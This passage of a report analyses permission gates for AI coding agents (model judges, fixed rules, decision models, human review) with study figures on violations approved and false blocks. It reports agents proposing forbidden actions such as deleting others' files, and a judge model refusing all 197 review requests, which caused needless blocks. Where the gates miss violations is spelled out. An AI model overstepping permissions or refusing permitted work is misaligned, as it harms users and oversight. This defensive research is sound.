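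Ji and colleagues note that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the tasks were much harder. The figures also date from April 2026, but newer versions had similar trouble. Yang and colleagues tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same tasks and traced the judges' failures to missing information. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the judge had no way of knowing that. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke restrictions that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result.

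The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the judges evaluate the same actions again.

| Product | Violations approved, original request | Violations approved, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
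| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits also helped the agents. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a busy engineer's might be incomplete or wrong.

Stronger judges did not make up for the missing information, and Codex and Qwen Code did no better with them. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused all 197 requests for a detailed review. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so false blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

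A limit precise enough to help a judge this much may also be precise enough for a fixed rule. For example, if the system records who owns each file, code can compare the owner with the user without a judge.

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, also found that judges did better with clearer rules. A decision model answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. In Beno's gate, the model scores an action against each rule, and ordinary code turns the scores into a verdict. With one-sentence rules, the model Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of hazards and needlessly interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. When the rules included examples of what they did and didn't cover, it caught 98.2% of hazards and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions. Beno works for a company that sells such a gate, and other models wrote and labelled the test cases, so results on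 real work may be less favourable.

More context doesn't always produce the right decision. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 135 pairs of scenarios to test whether ten models could tell authorized requests from unauthorized ones. The models handled both scenarios correctly in 5.8% of pairs. Adding labels that showed where each tool result came from and a list of what the user could do raised this to 49%, but the models still failed 37% of authorized requests. Siu and colleagues conclude that authorization checks belong in the harness.

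### Code and a judge in the same gate

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a "decision gate" that divides each policy between code and a decision model. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the policy into code and yes-or-no questions. Code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. The decision model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. An answer counts as "no" only if the model assigns "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

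The researchers tested the parts separately on the 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Decision model only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and decision model | 72.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without checking it | 50.0% |

Code alone produced most of the gain. The decision model added only two more tasks, which could easily be chance in a single trial. The last row suggests that GPT-4.1 benefited from the checks and not just from a second attempt. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, however, sending changes back without checking them helped as much as the full gate.

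The share of airline tasks solved in all three attempts rose for four of the six agents tested and fell for the other two. On telephone support tasks, it rose for all eight agents tested, by an average of 16.9 points, but that gain disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer.

The decision model cost about $0.0017 per airline task, compared with $0.0231 for GPT-4.1 in the same role, and the agent completed about as many tasks with either. A company can therefore check far more actions with a decision model on the same budget.

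The gate can send a change back only twice, after which the agent's next proposal goes through unchecked. A company that needs enforcement would have to block the action at that point or pass it to a person. The questions cover the company's policy but not everything the customer wanted. In the development data, 42 of the 101 incorrect changes violated nothing that the compiled questions check.

### Rules first, then a judge, then a person

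A sensible arrangement uses each kind of check for the decisions it handles best:

1. Fixed rules deny actions that are never acceptable, such as a payment to an unapproved supplier.
2. Fixed rules send rare, high-stakes actions to a person.
3. Fixed rules allow routine actions that can do little harm.
4. A judge decides the remaining cases and passes doubtful ones to a person.

The judge should not be able to override a denial, because anyone who could persuade the judge could then get past the rules. Claude Code roughly follows this order. Its deny rules apply before the judge, and according to Anthropic, a command that matches an ask rule still prompts the user in auto mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that a scheduled run also stops at such a rule and waits for an answer, so a company should make sure someone is there to respond.

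Auto mode also has "hard denies", actions that the judge should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A model still decides whether an action belongs in that category, so refusal isn't guaranteed. A fixed rule is safer if it can identify the action.

Fixed rules can also improve how a product uses the judge's verdict. Codex's judge rates how well the user's request authorizes an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, Codex approved 22 of 84 forbidden actions, including 16 that the judge had rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky. A rule that blocked every action rated poorly authorized would have stopped those 16, leaving 6. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so it is unknown how many permitted actions it would also block.

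### When two checks make the same mistake

Suppose fixed rules miss 20% of violations and a judge misses 10%, and an action has to pass both. The share that gets through is:

missed by both = missed by the rules × share of those that the judge also misses

If the rules miss 20% of violations and the judge misses 10%, the combined miss rate depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, the judge misses 10% of the violations that get past the rules, and the combined rate is 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. If the rules also miss every violation that the judge misses, the judge misses half of what gets past the rules, and the combined rate is 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%, the same as the judge alone. Out of 1,000 violations, the combined system would miss 20 in the first case and 100 in the second.

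Rules and model-based judges often make the same errors because they lack the same fact. If nobody has recorded who owns a file, neither can reliably protect it. Two judges may also share weaknesses. *Think Before You Act* cites research in which a decision model and language-model judges made many of the same mistakes.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the judge missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' decisions had been independent of the judge's, they would have caught about 16 of those (13.6%), but they caught only 6. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110, or from 11.0% to 10.4%. A company should therefore test its checks on the same set of violations and count how many get past all of them, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

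Each extra check can add false blocks. If the rules wrongly block 1% of legitimate actions and the judge wrongly blocks 4%, together they block between 4% and 5%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

People are most useful as a check when they have few decisions to make and each one matters. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of that gap must reflect the difference between a routine command and a whole plan, but it suggests that people pay attention when a decision seems important. Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
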